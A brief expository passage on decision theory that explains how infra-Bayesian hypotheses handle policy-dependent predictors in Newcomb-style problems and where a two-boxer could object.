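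Infra-Bayesian hypotheses include more of the link between an agent's choice and its predictor or copy than an embedded agent's hypotheses do. They specify what would follow from each policy, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether to condition on its act or intervene on it. Its decision rule must still compare whole policies instead of single acts and settle what to assume about the parts of the world that its hypotheses leave open. A two-boxer can reject the comparison of whole policies, and can also refuse to admit a hypothesis in which a box's contents vary with a policy that didn't cause them.
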